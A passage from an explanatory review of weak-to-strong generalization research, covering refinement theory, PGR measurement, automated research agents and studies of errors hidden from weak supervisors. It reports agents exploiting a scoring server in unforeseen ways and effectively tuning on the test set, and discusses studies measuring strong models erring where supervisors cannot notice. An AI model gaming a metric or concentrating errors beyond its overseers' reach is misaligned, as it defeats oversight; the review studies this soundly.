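Suppose the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, c is 0.8, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with 14% of the labels (e = 0.14). The student's error is then at most 10%, half the supervisor's. If c were 0, the formula would guarantee only an error of at most 34%. A student that copied every label would have an error of 20%, but with c = 0.8 and e = 0 the formula would put its error below zero. So no student can copy every label and also meet the conditions.

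Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers. On negative reviews that contained the key words, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%, even in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The student corrected mistakes on the negative reviews, where expansion was strong (estimated c = 0.85), but kept them on the positive reviews, where it was weaker (estimated c = 0.50).

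The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. Its error in the worst run was 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. For this to work, unlabelled examples need neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples, in roughly the right proportions. In the simplest case, with c = 1 and a robust student, the limit on the error is

$$\frac{e-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}$$

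apart from a small allowance for groups too small to count. With α = 0.2 and e = 0.26, it is 10%. Correction and extension are the two effects that Shi and colleagues used to explain why a strict filter hurts.

The conditions are more useful for explaining a success than for predicting one, because measuring c requires ground truth. Computing c exactly is also intractable, so the researchers estimated it by retraining the student on different samples and taking the lowest value, which could miss the worst case.

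### Learning hard features from easy ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) ask which training examples allow a strong model to correct its weak supervisor's errors. They distinguish easy features, which both models can use, from hard features, which only the strong model can use. The useful examples contain both, and the share of such examples in a dataset is its overlap density. The weak model labels these examples correctly using the easy features, and the strong model can then learn how the hard features relate to the labels.

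Suppose 1,000 examples include 400 with only easy features, 300 with only hard features and 300 with both. The weak model is right 95% of the time when an example has easy features, and guesses between two labels when it doesn't. Of the 300 examples with both kinds of feature, 285 have correct labels and 15 have wrong ones, so the student can clearly learn the hard features from them. The examples with only hard features have about 150 correct and 150 wrong labels, so the student can learn nothing from them. The weak model is right on about 81.5% of examples overall. If the student learns the hard features from the examples with both, it could reach about 95% accuracy.

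The student therefore has 300 examples for learning hard features, not 1,000. Adding more easy examples would raise label accuracy without helping the student on hard questions. A strict confidence filter may have the same effect, since the supervisor is most confident on easy questions.

Shin and colleagues also offer a way to find the useful examples without ground truth. They first set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, which probably contain only hard features. Among the rest, they look for examples whose representations resemble those of the examples they set aside. They tried this on 19 datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, training only a simple classifier on the strong model's activations. Accuracy generally rose with the proportion of overlapping examples. On some datasets the student approached the strong ceiling, but on others it did worse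 than its supervisor because there were too few overlapping examples or the method identified them too poorly.

### When more training brings the mistakes back

A student may correct its supervisor's mistakes early in training but learn to repeat them later. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove the early correction for small neural networks trained on artificial data with easy and hard features. With enough data, the student at some point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including those the weak supervisor mislabeled.

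In their experiment, the supervisor was right on 85.1% of test examples. A student trained on 20,000 weak labels reached nearly 100% accuracy, which then fell with further training. The researchers observed this decline but didn't prove it. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, those examples contribute little more, so the wrong labels supply most of the remaining training signal. This resembles the overfitting that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling.

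More weakly labelled data can also make it easier for the student to copy its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that are both linear models with p parameters, where the student trains until it fits its labels exactly. With p or more weakly labelled examples, the student reproduces the supervisor perfectly. With fewer, it can keep only part of the supervisor's solution, and it tends to keep the directions in which the inputs vary most. The student improves on the supervisor if those directions contain most of the useful signal and the others contain most of the error. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion and does not improve on the supervisor.

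Limiting the data can therefore act as a filter, though too little data also removes the signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues in which additional teacher-labelled examples eventually made language models overfit to their teacher. The linear theory doesn't show that this overfitting has the same cause.

### Refinement as a choice between concepts

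These theories are about training on the weak labels themselves. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse refinement, where the strong model writes new labels first. They assume that a language model's answers depend on a latent concept, a hidden variable such as a persona, a type of task or a way of explaining things. The pretrained strong model mixes many concepts:

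$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

Here p(k | x) is the weight the strong model gives to concept k on question x, and p(y | x, k) is its probability of giving answer y under that concept. The ideal trained model has the same answer probabilities as the strong model under each concept but uses different weights, q(k | x). The weak supervisor has the right concept but answers less well, so refinement should take the concept from the weak supervisor and the answers from the strong model.

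In one experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 was taught to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. After seeing other examples of Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 also answered in pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman.

In-context refinement, which Yang and colleagues used to get their strong model's first answers, puts a few weak labels in the prompt as examples. The researchers then fine-tune the strong model on its answers. The strong model doesn't need to copy the mistakes in the examples, because it uses them mainly as evidence of which concept to apply. However, the method can only bring out a concept that the strong model already has.

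### An error that more questions do not remove

The strong model may infer the wrong concept from the examples. A later paper from the same group, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, works out the consequence. Let P(k | x, k′) be the probability that the strong model uses concept k when the examples come from concept k′. The weights behind the refined labels are then

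$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k')$$

and the refined answers are a mixture with these weights instead of the ideal ones.

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 10% off the reduced price. Concept A applies the discounts one after the other, which is correct. Concept B adds them to get 30%. The ideal model always uses A, but the strong model confuses the two concepts 10% of the time. The weight on A in the refined labels is

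$$\hat q(A)=1\times0.9+0\times0.1=0.9$$

If A gives the right answer 95% of the time and B never does, 85.5% of the labels refined with a 90:10 mixture of the two are right. Refining 1,000 questions produces about 95 errors that a model using only A would have avoided, and refining 100,000 produces about 9,500. Adding questions helps the student learn this mixture more precisely but doesn't change it. The errors also share a cause, so they won't cancel out as unrelated errors might.

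The same thing happens when the ideal model uses both concepts. If it should use A 70% of the time and B 30%, the same confusion gives A a weight of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. This confusion would leave only a 50:50 mixture unchanged.

The theorem is about the whole distribution of answers, not accuracy. If the strong model uses B on a random 10% of its attempts at every question, the trained student's most probable answer may still come from A, and choosing the most common answer would then remove the error. But if the strong model always uses B on one question in ten, which is also 10% confusion, the most common answer to those questions is wrong.

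### What more examples in the prompt can do

The error is irreducible only with respect to the number of refined questions. Adding examples to the prompt can reduce it. Somerstep and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the weight on wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, n. Its contribution to the student's error is at most proportional to

$$\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{p(k)}{p(k^*)}\,e^{-n\rho}$$

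where k* is the right concept, p(k) is the strong model's initial weight on concept k, and ρ measures how clearly the weak examples indicate the right one. A weaker supervisor has a smaller ρ, so the strong model needs more examples.

Suppose two concepts start out equally likely and each example in the prompt doubles the odds of the right one. After three examples the odds are 8 to 1, leaving an 11% chance of the wrong concept. After ten they are 1,024 to 1, leaving about 0.1%. But if the weak model's mistakes make its answers look more like the wrong concept, each example instead lowers the odds of the right one, so a longer prompt makes the wrong concept more likely.

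The proof excludes this possibility by assuming that the concepts are completely unrelated, that the weak answers point only towards the right concept, and that the strong model treats the examples as independent evidence. For a more realistic model of text, the researchers give a condition that is easier to interpret. Roughly, the weak supervisor's answers must be closer to what the strong model would write under the right concept than to what the weak supervisor would write under any wrong one.

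Prompt length also limits the number of examples. The experiments used five for the pirate persona, three for GSM8K and two for MATH. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* shows that with a fixed number of examples, a wrong concept generally keeps some weight unless those examples are impossible under that concept.

The strong model can also leave errors when it is shown one weak label at a time and asked to improve the answer. In another experiment by Somerstep and colleagues, the weak labels were short biographies of notable women with deliberate factual errors. One described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist and replaced the Apollo 13 rescue with the rescue of an invented ship, *Arctic Explorer 13*. The refined version corrected her profession but kept the ship. The method still worked well overall. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy,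 which GPT-4o scored out of ten, was 8.97 before training, 7.80 after training on the faulty biographies and 9.03 after training on the refined ones.

### Results on personas and maths

The pirate experiment scores accuracy and style separately, so it can show whether the strong model learned the concept without the mistakes. The table shows the scores out of ten that GPT-4o gave GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

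| Training method | Content, Llama2-7b as supervisor | Style, Llama2-7b | Content, Falcon-7B | Style, Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 7.58 | 5.70 |
| Chain through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 | 2.88 | 4.49 |
| Weak and strong answers together | 7.92 | 2.38 | 6.14 | 3.57 |

With Llama2-7b, the chain taught the style best but greatly reduced accuracy. The last method, a substitute for the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, gave each question two training answers, one from each model. It protected accuracy but taught little of the style. Refinement best balanced style and accuracy, though the style transferred only partly from Falcon.

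For maths, Somerstep and colleagues used the weak solutions from Yang and colleagues' experiments. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on these solutions did not improve its accuracy on GSM8K or MATH with any of the three supervisors, and often made it much worse. Training on refined solutions did improve its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate after training on refined solutions than on weak ones, but little better than it had been without training.

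*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* also reports that, on GSM8K, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on GPT-4o's solutions worked better than refinement, and presents this result as consistent with its theorem. But GPT-4o is a stronger model, so its solutions may have taught GPT-3.5-Turbo something new. The gap could therefore come from ordinary distillation as well as from confusion between concepts.

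### Identifying the concepts and matching them

The same paper describes a procedure that would remove the error in theory:

1. Separate the strong model's answers into their underlying concepts.
2. Do the same for the weak labels, and estimate how often each concept occurs.
3. Match each concept in the weak labels to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's answers under each concept with the weights estimated from the weak labels.

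In the discount example, step 2 would find that all the weak labels use A. Step 3 would match this to the strong model's version of A, and step 4 would use only answers from that concept. This procedure combines evidence from the whole dataset, whereas in-context refinement makes a separate, possibly wrong guess for each question. As the amount of data from both models grows, the procedure's result approaches the ideal model.

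The guarantee depends on three demanding conditions. Different sets of concepts must never produce the same distribution of answers, or the data couldn't show which set is correct. Each weak concept must be clearly closer to its counterpart than to any other concept. The researchers must also know the mathematical form of the answers under each concept, which nobody knows for a large language model solving maths problems. The paper calls the procedure idealised and says it may not be practical for such tasks.

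The researchers tested a simplified version of the matching procedure on a persona task with GPT-4o-mini. They treated the strong model as a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona, grouped its answers by similarity, and trained it on the group closest to the weak labels. Training directly on weak labels reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the desirable persona. The matching procedure preserved accuracy and fully transferred the persona. This is encouraging, but two distinct personas are much easier to separate than correct and incorrect ways of reasoning.

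### Why the two results are compatible

Lang and colleagues show that training on weak labels can correct errors in those labels, while Somerstep and colleagues prove that it leaves a lasting error. The results are compatible because the two groups assume different kinds of mistakes.

In the film-review theory, examples with wrong labels have neighbours with correct ones. Because the strong model knows these examples are similar, it can't fit the mistakes without losing accuracy elsewhere. The main case in the latent concept theory is a supervisor with a consistent bias. If the supervisor makes every price estimate 10% too high, no example has a correctly labelled neighbour, so the strong model can fit the biased estimates perfectly.

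Somerstep and colleagues' model also includes a supervisor whose answers are right on average but contain random noise. Training on this supervisor's labels alone approaches the right answer, but it needs more data than training on ground truth. The lasting error therefore comes from a supervisor's bias rather than from weak supervision itself. Li and Cai's distinction between filtered and inherited errors is consistent with both theories.

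The theories also imply different remedies. If the mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours, training on the weak labels may be enough. If the mistakes form a consistent bias, it is better to use the labels only as evidence about the task and let the strong model write the answers.

### Beyond one refinement step

The theorem on refined labels covers one refinement step. It does not cover repeated rounds, or methods in which a supervisor or other outside judge compares the new answers with the old ones.

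Repeating the refinement could make the error larger or smaller. Suppose each round's labels become the next round's examples, and the strong model confuses A and B 10% of the time in each round. The weight on A falls from 90% to 82%, then to 75.6%, and eventually approaches 50%. But if the prompt contains many examples and nine in ten use A, the strong model may recognise A as the intended concept and use it almost every time. Refined examples may also be easier to interpret than the original weak labels.

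The result of Oh and colleagues gives another reason why timing could matter. If training stopped at the right point, their student would relabel every training example correctly for the next student, but with too much training it would pass on many of the supervisor's mistakes.

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model, repeatedly training a new student on the previous student's labels eventually does harm. They analyse only one student, but their formula for how much a student keeps can be applied to each student in turn, with fresh questions each time. If each student keeps 95% of a useful direction and 50% of a noisy one, about 77% of the useful direction and 3% of the noisy one remain after five rounds. After 50 rounds, less than 8% of the useful direction remains. Each student in this model starts with no knowledge of its own, whereas a pretrained model can add correct answers that its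 teacher lacked.

The formula for refined labels leaves out the information a judge adds. In the discount example, a judge that can recognise B's answers could keep many of them out of the dataset, and whether the labels improve would then depend on the break-even calculation for ILR. A judge that, like B, adds the two discounts together would prefer B's answers in every round.

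## Measuring improvement and testing whether it transfers

Researchers running weak-to-strong experiments hide ground truth from the strong model but use it themselves to set filter thresholds and decide how many rounds to run. Someone whose task nobody can check would have to make these choices without it. Published results therefore tend to show how well a method works with good settings, and a real user might do worse.

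### Choosing settings without ground truth

The choice of threshold can substantially affect accuracy. When Shi and colleagues retested their Deepseek models on 5,000 MATH questions, first-stage filter thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50% gave accuracies of 19.96%, 17.58% and 16.84%, respectively. Higher thresholds make the labels more accurate, so choosing a threshold by label quality would tend to produce a less accurate model.

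Agreement among the model's own answers isn't a reliable guide either. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B trained on its own majority answers to AIME problems. The share of solutions that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in a run with ground truth and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. In the collapses described earlier, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that neither agreement nor token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, showed which hard science problems a majority vote would help with.

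A sudden jump in these signals may be more informative than a high level. When the model of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed, its reward and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output had moved from the original model's, both jumped. The jumps came around when test accuracy began to fall, and a user could see them without ground truth. But a user watching for jumps would miss a slower decline, or a model that settles on wrong answers without collapsing.

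Shafayat and colleagues recommend a stopping rule that uses ground truth for only 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set they tried, so the known answers could perhaps come from a related task. A set this small is enough to detect a collapse, but it is less useful for choosing between thresholds because at 40% accuracy the standard error on 174 problems is 3.7 points.

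Newer methods try to make the model's own signals more reliable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that uses the model's confidence in each step of a solution, one that discards uncertain majority answers, and one that tries to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. It concludes that these methods reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Wilson and colleagues explain why wrong majority answers often do little harm, but they also think it is still unclear when training without labels works.

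### How uncertain PGR is

Even with ground truth, PGR can be a very imprecise measure. Shi and colleagues' Llama 3 result on GSM8K, a PGR of 120% with only 5.56 points between floor and ceiling, is a good example. The test has 1,319 questions, so an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1319}}\approx0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Dividing by the gap turns this into about 20 points of PGR.

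The floor and ceiling are also estimates from the same test. If all three accuracies have a standard error of σ and their errors are independent, then approximately

$$\mathrm{SE(PGR)}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}\sqrt{1+(1-\mathrm{PGR})^2+\mathrm{PGR}^2}$$

With a PGR of 1.2, this gives a standard error of about 31 percentage points, so the 95% range would be roughly 60% to 180%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because the models answer the same questions, so part of the error cancels out.

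The improvement in accuracy is much more certain than the PGR. The 6.3-point gain over training on all weak labels is about 83 more correct answers, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. The method clearly helped in this case, but we can't tell from this test whether it recovered most of the gap or all of it.

Reporting only the best setting inflates the result further. If the 16 threshold combinations were equally good and their sampling errors independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.9 points above the true accuracy, which is equivalent to 34 points of PGR. The real bias must be smaller, again because the models share the same test questions.

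With a threshold of 40%, the first-stage Deepseek model exactly matched the strong ceiling on 500 MATH questions, a PGR of 100%, but its PGR on the larger test of 5,000 questions was 76%. The best pair of thresholds also changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the smaller test is reliable, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that the method helps, but not if it is to measure how much of the gap it closes.

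Averaging PGR over several datasets can make the problem worse, so *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) averages the scores before calculating the ratio. Suppose a method gains 10 points on a dataset with a gap of 20 and loses 2 points on one with a gap of 1. The two PGRs are 0.5 and −2, which average to −0.75. Averaging the gains and gaps first gives 8/21, or 0.38, which more fairly describes a method that gained much more than it lost.

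### What a PGR above 100% means

A PGR above 100% means the strong model scored higher than a copy of itself trained by one particular method on ground truth. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the lead was 1.14 points, or 15 questions, which is within chance variation.

When the lead is real, it usually depends as much on how the ceiling was set as on the method. As with the chess models, another training recipe might have raised the ceiling. Shi and colleagues used finished chat models as supervisors, and the step-by-step solutions these models wrote may have been better training material than the reference solutions. That would be a useful finding, but it wouldn't show that weak supervision is better than knowing the answers.

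PGR also leaves out an obvious alternative. In the standard experiment, the weak supervisor learns from ground truth, and the researchers could have trained the strong model on the same examples. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds the outperforming ratio:

$$\mathrm{OPR}=\frac{\text{excess error of the strong model trained on the supervisor's ground truth}}{\text{excess error of the strong model trained on weak labels}}$$

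Excess error is the error above the lowest achievable level. Suppose it is 30% for the supervisor, 10% for the strong ceiling and 15% for the strong model after training on weak labels, which gives a PGR of 0.75. If training the strong model directly on the supervisor's training examples gives 12%, OPR is 0.8, and the weak labels produced a worse model than direct training despite the high PGR. This comparison matters for anyone who has some ground truth, but less when the supervisor is a person whose knowledge doesn't exist as a dataset.

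### AI agents searching for better methods

PGR is a convenient target for automated research because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. In the April 2026 study mentioned at the start, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels to choose between two chatbot replies. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base.

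Each agent worked in its own computing environment, with a different and deliberately vague starting direction. The agents could run experiments, share findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. They could not see the correct labels. The agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, using 800 cumulative hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a lower PGR, just under three times the human result.

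The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were in effect using the test set to choose their methods. Some agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen.

The study describes five of the agents' methods in detail.

| Method | PGR | How it uses the weak labels |
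|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with evolution strategies | 0.93 | Gives more weight to labels that match a pattern in the strong model's activations |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Treats them as unreliable evidence and combines them with the strong model's judgement |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the strong model's internal representations |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the half with the highest supervisor confidence, then on all of them |
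| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Replaces them through cross-labelling, then softens the new labels that the strong model learns least from |

The method that scored 0.93 relies heavily on consistency. It searches the strong model's activations for a pattern that gives opposite results when the two replies swap places. The pattern divides the replies into two groups but doesn't show which group is better, so the method picks the group that agrees with most of the weak labels. The strong model then trains briefly on the weak labels, giving much less weight to those that conflict with the pattern.

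After that, the method no longer uses the weak labels. It makes small random changes to the model and moves it in the directions that raise the average of

$$\bigl(1-|p-(1-p')|\bigr)\cdot|2p-1|$$

where p is the model's probability that the first reply is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the model favours the same reply both times and scores 0.8. If both are 0.9, it favours whichever reply comes first and scores only 0.16. However, a model that always preferred the longer reply would also do well on this measure. The weak labels have to steer it towards the right preference before this stage begins.

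The EM posterior method (short for expectation–maximisation) uses Bayes' rule to correct weak labels. Suppose the strong model initially gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the weak label is B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on questions like this, the new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61$$

so the method overrules the weak label. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 0.21 and the label would stand. Without ground truth, the method estimates the supervisor's reliability from signs such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels, then uses the result to correct the labels again, for two rounds.

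### Whether the gains transferred

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on checking maths solutions and checking code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. It depended on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code.

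The researchers then tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The best version improved held-out accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In the detailed study, the method had scored 0.78, well below the agents' best result of 0.97, although Anthropic's summary calls it their most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says the best method was tested. Nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs on a production model.

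The method failed because it corrects weak labels with the strong model's initial preferences, which were too faint on the production data to correct much. Wen and colleagues had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better, but they didn't test this. One trial of one method is little evidence that the approach can't work at scale, but it does show that a high PGR on small models is a poor predictor of a gain on a large one.

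*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a follow-up from August 2026, moved away from PGR and had agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. But Anthropic notes that the researchers checked for damage to only a limited set of other abilities, and didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Anthropic plans more work on production-grade models.

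*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why success on a measurable target may not carry over to the problem that matters. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on substitute measures such as PGR, and people often misjudge how much these reveal. Optimisation makes this harder, because the mistakes that remain in an agent's work will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Results from similar agents may also share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

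### Test sets that make the problem too easy

A method can also look reliable because of the questions researchers choose. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers from a model without labels, or with labels only for an easier task. They argue that standard test sets have three convenient features that real tasks may lack: truth is the most noticeable difference between the answers, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has a definite answer.

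The researchers removed each of these in turn. In one test, they added extra punctuation, or a character's approval, to a random one of two GSM8K solutions, and the model had to pick the correct solution. In another, the model had to judge whether political statements were true, and most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. To test unbalanced data, the researchers trained methods for detecting malicious computer commands on sets where 50%, 99% or all of the examples were safe. They also mixed maths solutions with statements of political opinion to see whether the methods would be less confident about claims that have no correct answer.

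No method did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly. Even these results relied on some ground truth. Several of the methods find a direction in the model's activations without identifying which end means "true", so the researchers chose the end that scored better. They also chose the model layer that performed best on the original GSM8K data.

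Many weak-to-strong training methods use the same signals. The agents' best documented method begins with one of the techniques that Canavan and colleagues tested, then uses weak labels to choose the direction. A weak supervisor may therefore be most valuable for ruling out patterns that are consistent but unrelated to the task. If the supervisor's own labels follow the wrong pattern, such as a preference for confident-sounding replies, it can't rule that pattern out, and nothing would reveal the failure without ground truth.

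### Errors where the supervisor is uncertain

An average score can also hide where a model's errors fall. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, asked whether a strong model might behave well on questions its supervisor understands and worse on those it doesn't. (This is a different Yang from the one behind the agreement filter.)

In one experiment, weak models learned to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones, then labelled 4,000 pairs of replies to train stronger models. Some strong models learned only from these labels. Others also had a conflicting goal, either a direct reward for some harmful choices or 4,000 extra examples that favoured helpfulness. The conflict made these models get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

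The researchers counted a question as known to a model if a copy trained on ground truth gave the right answer at least 75% probability. Their deception score is

$$\frac{\text{new errors on questions known to the strong model but not the weak one}}{\text{all new errors caused by the conflict}}$$

If the conflict causes 200 new errors and 60 are on such questions, the score is 0.3. With reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. The scores rose as the gap between the models widened. The same pattern appeared with preference optimisation and with models up to Llama 3 70B.

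A positive score isn't enough to show deception, although Yang, Shen and colleagues treat it as sufficient. If only the strong model can correctly answer 30% of the questions that could go wrong, errors that fall at random will also give a score of 0.3. This share grows with the gap between the two models, because stronger models can answer more questions. The researchers compared the growth of the score and the share for one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, and found that the score grew faster. This is better evidence that errors concentrate on those questions.

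A simpler explanation than deception is that the strong model learns least firmly where its supervisor is uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how to steal electricity, the weak model gave the safe reply a probability of only 0.43, while the strong model trained on ground truth gave it 0.99. After training on weak labels, the strong model gave it 0.53, barely enough to count as correct. Adding the helpfulness examples lowered this to 0.30. A small shift was therefore enough to change the answer, whether or not the strong model had any information about what its supervisor knew.

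This would also explain why keeping only the weak labels that were both correct and confident didn't lower the deception scores. That filter removes the questions on which the supervisor is uncertain, so the strong model learns even less about them. Passing the labels through an intermediate model lowered the scores to a limited extent, presumably because the intermediate model knows some of the answers that the first supervisor doesn't.

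The study is also limited because the researchers ran each experiment once, and nearly all of the experiments concerned harmlessness. They found higher error rates on these questions even without a conflicting goal, but acknowledge that wrong weak labels could be the cause. Either way, the errors are a practical problem because the supervisor is least able to notice them on these questions. Lang and colleagues concede that this could make their method of predicting when the strong model's answers are reliable fail.

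Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, later measured a related problem without needing a conflicting goal or a strong ceiling. They calculated the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong while the weak model was unsure. The strong model counted as confidently wrong if it gave the better of two replies a score below 0.25, and the weak model counted as unsure if it gave that reply a score between 0.25 and 0.75. They used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences, and trained each model with either SFT or reinforcement learning.

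| Training of weak model, then strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The share was higher whenever the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, but it also depended on the supervisor. With a strong model trained this way, the supervisor that led to more of these errors on one dataset led to fewer on the other.

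Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the strong model's confidence scores as an early warning. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between this spread and the share of confident errors was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Part of this relationship follows from the definition, since a model whose scores all stay close to 0.5 can't make confident errors. The standard deviation of the scores was about 0.12 in the setting with the lowest share of confident errors and 0.30 in the setting with the highest.

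The researchers call their findings exploratory and haven't tested whether reducing the spread would prevent the errors. Their measure doesn't require training a strong model on ground truth, but it still needs comparisons for which people know the better reply. On a task too hard for people to judge, those comparisons would be missing for the questions where the weak supervisor most needs help.
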